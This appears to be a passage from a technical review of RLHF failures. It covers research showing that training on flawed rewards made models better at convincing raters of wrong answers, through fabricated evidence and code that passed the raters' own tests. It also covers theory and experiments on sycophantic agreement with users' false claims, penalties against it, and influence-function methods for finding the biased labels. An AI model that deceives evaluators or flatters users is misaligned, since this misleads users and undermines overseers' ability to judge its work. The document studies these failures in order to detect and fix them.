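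For the reading task, the researchers trained two reward models, one on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing its two simplest tests, which resembled the checks people wrote for themselves. Then 35 people with experience of reading tasks and 10 students with programming experience judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which.

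Training barely improved correctness, but the share of answers that people approved rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points. People also became worse at judging:

| Task and reward | Rater error, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
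| Programming, simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase. Carelessness doesn't explain it either, because the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, and the readers used their full time in both conditions. Between 71% and 90% of the raters, depending on the set-up, made more errors after training.

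The answers had changed. The trained reading model fabricated more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong choices, whereas the original sometimes started out defending one option and ended up defending the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the raters' own tests. Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

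The raters had three minutes to check an argument against a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which was too long to read in that time. The people whose judgements trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit, yet approval of wrong answers still rose by 24 points. It is not known whether raters with more time would also have approved the trained model's answers.

At an error rate of 58.5%, the readers did worse than chance. By the earlier formula for flipped labels, new labels collected at that rate would reverse the preferences, and a reward model trained on them would learn to favour the worse answer. The same people, working just as hard, had judged the original model's answers correctly more often than not. An audit of comparisons collected before training would therefore have underestimated the error in those collected afterwards. To measure the current error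 rate, developers need raters to judge the latest policy's answers to questions whose correct answers are known.

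## How a small bias in the comparisons grows into a large change in behaviour

When two answers in HH-RLHF differed in how much they validated the user, raters chose the more validating one 59% of the time. Shapira and colleagues show mathematically how such a slight preference could produce a model that agrees with most of the false claims its users make. Labels that lean towards agreement give agreeing answers a higher average score, and optimisation then multiplies the odds that the policy agrees. The proofs assume idealised training, so they don't establish that this happened in any particular model.

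### From the labels to a gap in the reward

Take one prompt in which the user states something false, and sort the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct them. Comparisons reveal nothing about a feature that both answers share, so only mixed pairs, which set an agreeing answer against a correcting one, can create a gap between the average scores of the two groups. Shapira and colleagues summarise the raters' bias on these pairs as the average log-odds that agreement wins:

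$$B=\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P(y_1\text{ beats }y_0)}{1-P(y_1\text{ beats }y_0)}\right]$$

Here $y_1$ is an agreeing answer and $y_0$ a correcting one, both drawn from the policy before optimisation, and $P$ is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$.

Suppose raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the reward model has unlimited data and flexibility. The score difference in each mixed pair then equals the log-odds that the agreeing answer wins. Averaging over the mixed pairs makes $B$ equal to the reward gap, which is the average score of agreeing answers minus that of corrections. If agreement wins every mixed pair 60% of the time, $B$ and the reward gap are both 0.405, like the gap for summaries in the earlier example.

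Agreement can win most mixed pairs and still score lower on average. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each have a 60% chance of beating a correction, while the tenth endorses something so alarming that its chance is only 1%. Agreement then wins 54% of mixed pairs. The log-odds are 0.405 for a 60% chance and −4.60 for a 1% chance, so the average log-odds $B$ is $0.9\times0.405-0.1\times4.60$, or −0.09. A dataset with one label per comparison doesn't reveal the odds for any single pair, so an investigator could easily take the log-odds of the pooled 54% win rate instead and get +0.16, which has the wrong sign.

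The sign can also fail to carry over when no set of scores fits the raters' choices. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which preferences run in a circle: one correction usually beats the other, which usually beats an agreeing answer, which nearly always beats the first correction. $B$ is +0.32, yet the best-fitting reward model scores agreeing answers 0.07 lower on average. They also prove how much misfit is tolerable. If all the true and predicted probabilities on mixed pairs lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, then

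$$\text{reward gap}\;\ge\;B-\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the average difference between the true and predicted probabilities. With $\delta=0.1$, a $B$ of 0.405 guarantees a positive gap only if the predictions are off by less than 3.6 percentage points on average.

A real reward model also generalises from one prompt to another. If raters prefer a warm tone in ordinary conversations, and agreeing answers tend to be warmer, the reward model may learn to favour agreement even if its training data contains no mixed pairs. Finding no bias in the mixed pairs therefore doesn't rule out a bias learned from the rest of the dataset.

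### From the reward gap to the policy

The policy that exactly maximises the usual objective has a simple form. If $\beta$ is the weight of the drift penalty and $b=1/\beta$, then

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{b\,r(x,y)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{b\,r(x,y)}\big]$$

Each answer keeps its original probability, multiplied by a weight that grows exponentially with its score. Shapira and colleagues call $b$ the tilt strength, and a weaker drift penalty makes it larger. Let $A$ be 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correction. Substituting the formula for the policy gives the change in the agreement rate:

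$$P_\pi(A=1)-P_{\text{ref}}(A=1)=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(A,\,e^{b\,r}\big)}{Z}$$

Agreement increases exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average weight than corrections under the original policy. For small $b$, the weight is roughly $1+br$, and the agreement rate changes by about $b\,p(1-p)$ times the reward gap, where $p$ is the original agreement rate and the reward gap is the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of corrections. Under weak pressure, the sign of this gap therefore determines whether agreement rises or falls.

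Odds make the effect of stronger pressure easier to follow:

$$\frac{P_\pi(\text{agree})}{P_\pi(\text{correct})}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. Suppose the original policy agrees 20% of the time, agreement wins 60% of mixed pairs, and all answers within a group have the same score. The original odds of agreement are 0.25, and $m_1/m_0$ is $e^{0.405b}$, or $1.5^b$. At a tilt strength of $b = 1$, the agreement rate rises to 27.3%. At $b = 5$ it is 65.5%, and at $b = 10$ it is 93.5%, although raters still prefer agreement in only 60% of mixed pairs.

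The effect also depends on how often the policy agreed with false claims before optimisation. Shapira and colleagues note that optimisation has little to amplify if a policy is confident enough in its own knowledge that it almost never agrees with them. A policy that starts at 1% instead of 20% agrees 7% of the time at a tilt strength of 5, but 37% of the time at 10, so a low starting rate gives only limited protection.

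Bhattacharjee and colleagues report figures from real labels that approximate a mixed-pair win rate. In three datasets, they counted the comparisons in which exactly one of the two answers agreed with the user inappropriately. The table shows how often the agreeing answer won these comparisons, and the agreement rates the formula predicts for a policy that starts at 20%.

| Dataset | Agreeing answer won | Tilt strength 1 | Tilt strength 5 | Tilt strength 10 |
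|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | 50% | 20% | 21% | 23% |
| Chatbot Arena | 55% | 24% | 42% | 68% |
| HH-RLHF | 58% | 26% | 55% | 86% |

Nobody has trained the policies in this table, and the win rates are rough. The rates pool many prompts, the other answer wasn't always a correction, and the agreeing answer may have won for unrelated reasons. The language models that graded the answers also gave matching grades on only 71% to 78% of them. Even so, an auditor could easily dismiss the difference between a 50% and a 58% win rate, but under strong optimisation it could determine whether the policy usually corrects its users or usually agrees with them.

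### Best-of-N and unusual answers

For best-of-N, Shapira and colleagues replace the exponential weight with a power of the answer's rank. If $U(y)$ is the share of the original policy's answers that score no higher than $y$, the change in the agreement rate is

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(A,\,U^{N-1}\big)$$

The proof assumes that no two answers have the same score, so the agreement rate in the worked example has to be calculated directly. Every agreeing answer outscores every correction, so best-of-8 returns an agreeing answer unless all eight samples are corrections. The agreement rate is therefore $1-0.8^8$, or 83%. This rate would be the same whether agreement won 51% or 99% of mixed pairs, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores.

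Best-of-8 has a much weaker effect when scores vary within each group. If the scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the averages still differ by 0.405, best-of-8 raises agreement from 20% to only about 30%. With the same reward model and a tilt strength of 5, the ideal policy would still reach 65.5%, because equal variation in the two groups multiplies their average weights by the same amount.

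Under strong optimisation, a few unusual answers can matter more than the averages. In the earlier case where one agreeing answer in ten was alarming, the average gap was slightly negative, so very weak optimisation would reduce agreement. But once the tilt strength passes about 0.1, the policy drops the alarming answers and favours the other agreeing ones. Agreement reaches 25% at a tilt strength of 1 and 63% at 5, and best-of-8 raises it to 80%.

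Shapira and colleagues warn of a related problem, in which a few agreeing answers earn extremely high scores. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 1% score 5. Corrections then score 0.95 higher on average. From a starting rate of 20%, agreement falls to 14% at a tilt strength of 0.5, but rises to 19% at 1 and 88% at 2. A test with light optimisation would show sycophancy going down. The concern is realistic because the most persuasive of thousands of false answers fooled the Claude 2 reward model.

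### How often public reward models favour agreement

To measure real reward gaps, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions from an evaluation set published by Sharma and colleagues. In each prompt, the user either tentatively suggests an answer or challenges the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" A language model wrote 64 answers to each prompt with instructions to support the user's view and 64 with instructions to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the answers.

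Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The proportion was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged a first answer. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, so these reward models don't favour agreement in general. The percentage doesn't reflect the size of the score gaps.

Some of the positive gaps may not reflect a preference for agreement with false claims. The researchers told the model to write agreeing answers without acknowledging that the user could be wrong, so those answers may have sounded more confident or encouraging, and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also contain no false claim. In one of the listed templates, the user suggests the correct answer, so a preference for agreement would be right. In another prompt, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and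 suggests blue.

The researchers then split the prompts by whether the gap favoured agreement, and used the same reward model for best-of-N selection among answers from a different model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the gap favoured agreement and fell on the others. Gaps measured on answers written to instructions therefore predicted what happened with answers that another model wrote without those instructions. This is more informative than the rise in agreement itself, which would be expected when selecting by a score that favours it.

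They also found more sycophancy in a public model trained with PPO than in the supervised model it started from. The reward used in that training may not resemble the three they measured, so this is weaker evidence for their account.

These experiments test the link from reward to behaviour but not the link from labels to reward, because Shapira and colleagues didn't examine the comparisons behind the three reward models. The theory that connects the two assumes infinite data, a reward model that can represent any preference, and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. Real reward models learn from limited data, and PPO only approximates the ideal policy. A gap in a public reward model could therefore come from its labels, its base model or the way it was fitted.

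### Working backwards from behaviour

Slightly biased labels can produce a very sycophantic policy, so an investigator can't tell from the policy's behaviour alone how biased the labels are. By the formula for the odds, if scores are constant within each group, the reward gap equals the change in the log-odds of agreement divided by the tilt strength. A rise in agreement from 20% to 65.5% would then imply that agreement wins 88% of mixed pairs at a tilt strength of 1, 60% at 5 and 55% at 10. Developers may not know the effective tilt strength, because training usually stops before the policy reaches its optimum.

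A small change in behaviour can also hide a serious fault in the reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed this using a language model as judge, which let them control the bias directly. They screened values by having a judge prioritise each one, and picked 20, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that led the judge to prefer the sycophantic answer in at least 17 of 20 scenarios. Claude Opus wrote the grading rubrics without any instruction about sycophancy. The social harmony rubric rewarded avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

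For each value, the researchers used GRPO to train Llama 3.2 3B twice, once with the value emphasised and once with its opposite emphasised. The difference in inappropriate agreement averaged 0.34 percentage points after 10 steps, 1.07 after 250 and 2.95 after 1,000, when the rates were 39.9% and 36.9%. That 3-point difference badly understates how strongly the rubrics favoured agreement, and it was still growing when training ended. Because the researchers had selected the values for this tendency, the result doesn't show how common such rubrics are. With 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions.

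The fault therefore has to be measured in the preference data itself, by counting how often the answer that agrees with the user beats one that disagrees when the user is wrong. The reward gap between agreeing and disagreeing answers on similar prompts then shows whether the reward model learned that preference.

### Raters who label answers to their own prompts

Shapira and colleagues offer two reasons why raters might favour agreement. A rater may find the agreeing answer kinder or more supportive without sharing the user's belief. Or the rater may hold the same false belief, so the agreeing answer looks correct. They conjecture, but haven't tested, that if the second reason matters, reward models will be more sycophantic when people label answers to their own prompts.

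Suppose raters who hold a false belief choose the answer that agrees with it 90% of the time, and other raters choose it 30% of the time. If the person who stated the belief labels the mixed pairs, the agreeing answer wins 90% of them. If an independent rater labels them, the agreeing answer wins 36% when 10% of people hold the belief and 54% when 40% do. The proposed remedy of using independent raters would therefore reduce the bias but not remove it, and it would help less with more common beliefs.

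Existing data give the conjecture mixed support. Chatbot Arena's voters, who judge answers to their own prompts, favoured answers that validated invalid moral claims far more than HH-RLHF's crowdworkers did. Overall, though, answers that agreed inappropriately won slightly less often in Chatbot Arena than in HH-RLHF.

The Community Alignment dataset would allow a better comparison. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced it, the same people first labelled answers to prompts they were given and then answers to prompts they wrote. Comparing the mixed pairs from the two stages would hold the raters constant, but the topics would still differ. The cleanest test would be to have other people relabel the answers to the self-written prompts.

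### Penalising agreement instead of changing the data

Since collecting unbiased labels may not be feasible, Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward during policy training. Their corrected reward subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from an answer that agrees with a false claim. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising above its original rate is

$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\;\frac1b\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

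They prove that, of all the policies meeting this condition, the one trained with this penalty is closest to the policy that ordinary training would produce. In the worked example, the required penalty $\lambda$ is 0.405 at every tilt strength and agreement stays at 20%, so the penalty prevents amplification but doesn't remove the original sycophancy. In less simple cases, the required penalty also depends on the tilt strength. With the rare agreeing answers that score 5, it is 0 at a tilt strength of 1 and 1.70 at a tilt strength of 2.

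A separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might not suit new prompts, so the researchers also derive a single penalty that holds the average agreement rate constant. With this single penalty, agreement could still rise on some prompts if it fell on others.

Either version needs a reliable detector of agreement. Suppose the detector misses one agreeing answer in ten, perhaps because the answer supports the user through selective framing instead of agreeing openly. With the penalty at 0.405, agreement in the worked example rises from 20% to 29% at a tilt strength of 5 and to 63% at 10, because optimisation shifts the policy towards agreeing answers that the detector misses. The developers must also know which prompts contain a false claim, because a penalty on all agreement would train the policy to contradict users who are right, much as removing the agreement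 direction made a reward model ignore correct suggestions.

Shapira and colleagues didn't test their penalty, but Papadatos and Freedman had already tried a similar one in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to score each answer's sycophancy from a reward model's internal activations, and subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward. They then had a language model comment on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, and used the reward to choose the best of up to 32 comments. As the number of comments to choose from grew, the chosen comment depended more on the user's opinion under the original reward, but less under the penalised one.

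That is good evidence that a penalty can reverse the direction of the effect under moderate optimisation. It doesn't show whether the comments were otherwise as good, which matters because the reason to use a minimal penalty is to preserve the rest of what the policy learned. Papadatos and Freedman also caution that probes can be brittle, and stronger optimisation than best-of-32 would be a harder test of them.

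Developers can make a related correction while fitting the reward model, if it scores answers as a weighted sum of named criteria. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes such a model, fitted to preferences that Google's Gemma produced when guided by Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted model gave it a positive weight. The researchers therefore also fitted a version in which undesirable behaviours couldn't have positive weights. Developers can correct a bias this way without finding the comparisons that caused it, provided that the criteria include the behaviour and the scores on each criterion are accurate.

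## Finding the responsible comparisons with influence functions

Developers who want to repair the data, instead of penalising the bias, need to know which labels to change. They could retrain the reward model without each comparison in turn and see when the unwanted preference weakens, but a dataset of 15,000 comparisons would require 15,000 training runs. Influence functions estimate the results of all those runs from a single trained model. They are a form of training-data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour.

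The statistician Frank Hampel introduced influence functions in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Before that, the largest networks they had been applied to had 300 million. Min and colleagues later used them on reward models.

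### The effect of one comparison

The investigator first collects a target set, a small set of trusted comparisons that show how the reward model should behave. If the model overvalues length, the target set might consist of comparisons in which the shorter answer is better. The influence function estimates how the loss on this set would change if one training comparison had slightly more weight in training.

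Let $\theta$ be the reward model's parameters and $\ell_i$ the Bradley–Terry loss on comparison $i$. Training minimises the average loss over $n$ comparisons. Giving comparison $i$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ moves the minimum to

$$\theta(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n \ell_j(\theta)+\varepsilon\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

The gradient of this expression is zero at the new minimum. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\varepsilon$, at $\varepsilon=0$, gives

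$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}+\nabla\ell_i=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes the curvature of the loss, or how quickly the loss rises as the parameters move away from the minimum in each direction. By the chain rule, the effect on the target loss $L_T$ is

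$$I_i=-\,\nabla L_T^\top\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i$$

A positive score means that the comparison raises the target loss and may have contributed to the failure, while a negative score means that it lowers the loss. Removing the comparison corresponds to $\varepsilon=-1/n$, so the predicted change in the target loss is $-I_i/n$. Some papers define influence by removal instead, which reverses the sign.

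For a preference loss, the gradient of one comparison is

$$\nabla\ell_i=-p_i\,\big(\nabla r(\text{chosen})-\nabla r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the reward model gives to the opposite label. Labels that contradict the model therefore tend to have the largest influence, in either direction. This helps in a search for errors, but it also means that a correct label on an unusual comparison can score highly.

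### A reward model with one weight

Suppose the reward model has a single weight $w$, which it adds to the score of the longer answer. Raters preferred the longer answer in three training comparisons and the shorter one in the fourth. The fitted probability that the longer answer wins is then 75%, and $w=\ln 3$, or 1.10.

At this weight, the gradient is −0.25 for each comparison that favours the longer answer and +0.75 for the one that favours the shorter. Each comparison contributes curvature of $0.75\times0.25$, so the average curvature is 0.1875. The estimated change in $w$ from removing one "longer" comparison is

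$$\Delta w\approx\frac14\times\frac{-0.25}{0.1875}=-0.33$$

Retraining on the remaining three comparisons gives $w=\ln 2$, or 0.69, so the true change is −0.41.

The estimate is too small mainly because it uses the curvature of all four comparisons, including the one the investigator removed. Using the curvature of only the other three, the same calculation gives −0.44, which is too large. The remaining error arises because the curvature increases as $w$ falls, but the calculation holds it fixed at its starting value.

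If the target set is one trusted comparison in which the shorter answer wins, its gradient is 0.75. Each "longer" comparison has an influence of +1, and the "shorter" one has an influence of −3. The formula predicts that removing a "longer" comparison will lower the target loss by 0.25. Retraining without that comparison lowers the loss by 0.29.

The approximation improves when each comparison is a smaller part of the data. With 3,000 "longer" comparisons and 1,000 "shorter" ones, the estimated effect of removing one comparison on $w$ is correct to within 0.02%. But an investigator who suspects a bias will want to remove many. Removing 2,000 "longer" comparisons would reduce $w$ to zero, while the sum of the individual estimates predicts a fall only to 0.43. Influence scores can therefore rank comparisons well but still be a poor guide to how many to change.

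### Making the calculation affordable

A reward model has too many parameters for anyone to invert its curvature matrix directly. Min and colleagues trained only the 42 million weights added by low-rank adaptation, but the matrix would still have about 1.8 quadrillion entries.

They used DataInf, a method that estimates the inverse from the gradients of the training comparisons. If $v_j$ is the gradient of comparison $j$, the approximation is

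$$H^{-1}\approx\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(I-\frac{v_jv_j^\top}{\lambda+v_j^\top v_j}\right)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small positive constant. Each term is the exact inverse of $\lambda I+v_jv_j^\top$, a simple stand-in for the curvature that one comparison contributes. DataInf averages these inverses instead of inverting the average. The investigator then needs only dot products between gradients and never has to build the full matrix.

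DataInf averages the inverses instead of inverting the average, so its estimates are approximate, and they depend on $\lambda$. In the example with four comparisons, it estimates a change in $w$ of −0.67 with $\lambda=0.01$ and −0.31 with $\lambda=0.1$. Changing $\lambda$ doesn't affect the ranking there because the model has only one weight, so every influence score is rescaled equally. In a model with millions of weights, it rescales some directions more than others and can change the ranking. Min and colleagues note that the worst-case error grows with the square of the number of parameters in each layer. They couldn't measure the actual error because computing exact influence for a model this large takes too much computation.

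Storage is another obstacle. The gradients of 100,000 comparisons would take up 15.6 terabytes, so without compression the computer has to calculate them at least twice. Min and colleagues compress each gradient from 42 million numbers to 65,536. They shuffle the entries, multiply each by +1 or −1 at random, divide them into 65,536 equal bins and add up each bin. The shuffle and signs are the same for every gradient. In the dot product of two compressed gradients, the products of unrelated entries have random signs and tend to cancel, so the result stays close to the dot product of the original gradients.

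For 100,000 comparisons, compression took 11.1 hours and the influence calculation took 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for DataInf without compression. Storage fell to 24.4 gigabytes, and accuracy at finding planted biases barely changed. An investigator with several suspicions saves more, because they can reuse the stored gradients and only have to compute new ones for each target set.

### Finding planted biases

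To test the method, Min and colleagues planted biases in comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, so they knew which labels were responsible. In one set of 15,000, they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer answer. In another, they flipped 4.17% to favour the answer that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated as more sycophantic. They trained a reward model from Llama 3 8B on each set. The target set for length had 2,629 held-out comparisons in which raters chose the shorter answer, and the sycophancy set had 171 in which they chose the less sycophantic answer.

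The table compares influence functions with other ways of ranking suspicious labels. The metric is AUROC, which here is the chance that a comparison with a deliberately flipped label ranks above a randomly chosen comparison without one.

| Ranking method | Length bias | Sycophancy bias |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Reward model's low confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
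| Reward model's uncertainty between the answers | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Mahalanobis distance from the target set | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Distance to the nearest target comparisons | 0.582 | 0.533 |

The last two methods measure how much a comparison's internal activations differ from those of the target set. Min and colleagues also showed GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro three examples, then asked them to pick the more helpful answer in each pair. At the same false-alarm rate, influence functions found 5 to 26 percentage points more of the planted flips than either model did.

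The length test omits a simple baseline, which is to flag every comparison in which the longer answer won. This would catch every planted flip, because they all favour the longer answer. In the held-out data, raters chose the longer answer 57% of the time. If the training data are similar, this rule has an AUROC of about 0.69, better than any of the other baselines in the table. Influence functions still do better, but much of their lead over those baselines comes from the investigator knowing that length is the problem. No rule this simple exists for sycophancy, so the 0.711 there is more useful.

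A high AUROC can also come with many false alarms when planted flips are rare. To catch 80% of the length flips, the investigator would also have to flag about 34% of the other comparisons. Roughly 790 of the 5,500 flagged comparisons would then be planted flips, or one in seven. For sycophancy, the proportion would be about one in sixteen. The scores therefore work better for choosing which comparisons people should read first than for changing labels automatically.

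### Checking the labels that raters gave

Min and colleagues also trained on the original labels and had people examine the 100 comparisons with the most harmful scores. Four judges, two of them authors, chose the more helpful answer in each pair without seeing the original label, and did the same for 100 random comparisons.

| Target set | Comparisons judged | Label wrong | Label right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
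| Shorter answers | 100 most harmful | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Shorter answers | 100 at random | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Less sycophantic answers | 100 most harmful | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Less sycophantic answers | 100 at random | 33 | 59 | 8 |

The judges rejected many more labels in the flagged comparisons, and the differences are too large to be due to chance. But developers who flipped all 100 labels flagged for length would correct 47 and spoil 38. They would gain much more by having people read those comparisons and flip only the labels that look wrong.

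It is less clear that length bias caused the 47 errors. In one flagged comparison, a user asked whom to call when locked out of a car. The rater chose a long answer about an app for finding a jump-start over a short one that suggested calling the manufacturer's roadside assistance number. The rater may have been impressed by the length, or may have skimmed the answer and missed that it solved a different problem. Some of the "wrong" labels may also reflect disagreement, since nobody asked the original raters to judge the pairs again.

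### Retraining after flipping the flagged labels

In an appendix, Min and colleagues took the datasets with planted biases, flipped the labels with the most harmful influence scores, and retrained the reward model. For the length bias, they report accuracy separately for held-out comparisons that the shorter answer won and those that the longer answer won. The last column averages the two accuracies, weighted by the number of comparisons in each group.

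| Training labels | Right when the shorter answer won | Right when the longer answer won | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| With planted length bias | 49.9% | 44.9% | 47% |
| Top 3.28% flipped | 54.5% | 42.8% | 48% |
| Top 6.56% flipped | 59.4% | 40.8% | 49% |
| Top 9.84% flipped | 64.1% | 38.1% | 49% |
| Original labels, no planted bias | 58.5% | 41.8% | 49% |

None of these reward models does better than chance overall, even though accuracy in the first column rises by 14 points and passes that of the model trained on the original labels. That model picked the shorter answer about 58% of the time, whether or not raters had preferred it. The model trained after the largest correction picked the shorter answer in 64% of the cases where this was right and 62% of those where it was wrong. The flips changed the preference for length in the intended direction, but they didn't make the model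 better at recognising when a shorter answer was better.

The sycophancy results are more encouraging. Flipping the top 6.26% of labels raised accuracy from 55.6% to 71.9% where raters had preferred the less sycophantic answer and lowered it from 74% to 68% where they had preferred the more sycophantic one. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 70%. The groups contain only 321 comparisons, however. In both experiments, the researchers also measured the improvement partly on the target set they had used to choose which labels to flip, so a fair test needs separate comparisons.

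### What the target set determines

Influence scores depend heavily on the target set. When Min and colleagues replaced a target set in which the shorter answer won with one in which the longer answer won, the AUROC for finding planted length flips fell from 0.800 to 0.202, almost an exact reversal of the ranking. Raters had judged the winning answers more helpful in both sets, so the scores mostly followed length rather than quality.

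To find the comparisons that caused a particular bias, an investigator must already suspect that bias and be able to collect examples without it. For example, influence functions won't show that a reward model overvalues apologies if nobody thought to build a target set about them.

The target set can be small, since performance levelled off at about 50 comparisons for length and 100 for sycophancy, but its examples need to resemble the training data. With a target set of 145 HelpSteer2 comparisons in which the shorter answer was more helpful, the AUROC for length fell to 0.620. HelpSteer2's prompts are more varied, and its answers come from a newer model. Simply flagging every comparison in which the longer answer won would probably do better than that.

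Counterfactual pairs would make a more precise target set, because features the two answers share tend to cancel in the gradient. Min and colleagues used ordinary comparisons, in which the shorter answer could also differ in accuracy or tone.

Developers who can't name the bias can use expert labels as the target set instead. Min and colleagues simulated this with two raters who weighed correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity differently. Alice, the expert, gave verbosity a negative weight and labelled 432 comparisons. Bob gave it a positive weight and labelled 8,218. They split Bob's comparisons into a more harmful and a less harmful half by their influence on Alice's labels, then fitted new weights for Bob that best separated the two halves. His agreement with Alice, initially about 73%, rose by 15.8 points, though the reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2 points.

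This approach treats every difference from the expert as something to correct, including differences of taste. It also relied on knowing which four qualities could matter and on both raters scoring those qualities identically, which real raters wouldn't do.

### Attributing wider changes in behaviour

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) used DataInf to study side effects of RLHF that nobody had deliberately introduced. They trained three Pythia models and Llama 7B on about 100,000 examples from HH-RLHF. On average, the models' agreement with stereotypes rose by 150%, their accuracy on questions about common misconceptions fell by 25%, and they leaked private information 12% more often. The models became better at recognising immoral actions, and their toxicity barely changed.

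The researchers suggest that the comparisons made the models more inclined to agree with users. This could explain the result for stereotypes, since that test measures whether the model agrees with a biased statement. However, most of the increase and most of the loss of accuracy came from supervised fine-tuning, which used the chosen answers without comparing them to the rejected ones. An investigator who examined only the reward model would have missed the main source of both problems.

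To trace the changes, they replaced the loss in DataInf with the one used at each stage: the language modelling loss for supervised fine-tuning, the Bradley–Terry loss for the reward model behind PPO, and the DPO loss. The method can therefore also trace a DPO policy's behaviour to comparisons. The target sets paired each model's answers from before and after the stage being traced.

They then averaged the influence scores over the training data to get a contribution score between −1 and 1 for each stage and behaviour. The published scores lie between −0.02 and 0.15, and the researchers take higher values to mean that more examples contributed to the change. This interpretation is doubtful because the gradients of all the training examples add up to zero at the minimum of the training loss. Their influence scores then also add up to zero, like the three scores of +1 and one of −3 in the earlier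 example. The same holds for DataInf. A fully fitted model would have an average of zero whatever it had learned from the data, so the published averages partly measure how far from the minimum training stopped.

Scores for single examples don't have this problem, and the paper gives some that match intuition. In one harmful example, a user asks how to steal an identity, and the answer that raters chose recommends malware. But the researchers picked these examples by judgement and then looked up their scores, so the match doesn't show that the scores would have found them. The researchers suggest removing such examples but don't report retraining without them.

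### Whether the scores predict retraining

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum at which the loss curves upward in every direction. A logistic regression can meet this condition, but a neural network usually doesn't. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) explains that for neural networks, influence functions instead approximate the proximal Bregman response function. This describes how the trained model would respond to a change in one example's weight while staying close to its current parameters and predictions. Retraining from scratch could produce a different model.

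Each set of scores also applies to only one trained model. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) warns against comparing scores from different checkpoints, because the curvature differs. So a drop in a comparison's score after a repair doesn't show that the comparison has become less harmful.

*Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) tested the scores directly by retraining a reward model. The experiment used Llama 3.2 1B and about 8,500 comparisons of short summaries, with 100 more as the target set. Removing the 10% of comparisons with the most harmful scores raised accuracy by at most 1.5%, which was not statistically significant. The target set didn't focus on a specific bias, so the method may have had little to find.

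Their scores did partly predict the effects of retraining. When they removed the 30% of comparisons that influence functions ranked as most helpful, accuracy fell to about 56%. Gradient similarity, which leaves out the curvature matrix, was better at finding helpful comparisons, and removing its top 30% reduced accuracy to chance. For harmful comparisons, though, it did about as well as random removal. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that curvature helps distinguish a surprising label from one that is merely unhelpful.

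Rare causes are harder to find. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples. The model complied with 0.5% of harmful requests after training on harmless examples alone and 90% after training on a mixture, so the harmful examples were clearly responsible. When they made up half the data, DataInf identified them as the most influential with 92.5% accuracy. When they made up 8%, its accuracy fell to 7.3%, while a method that compares the model's internal representations was still 97.7% accurate. Min and colleagues planted biases that were about as rare, but they pooled the gradients of a whole target set, which may average out some of the noise that affects a single target example.

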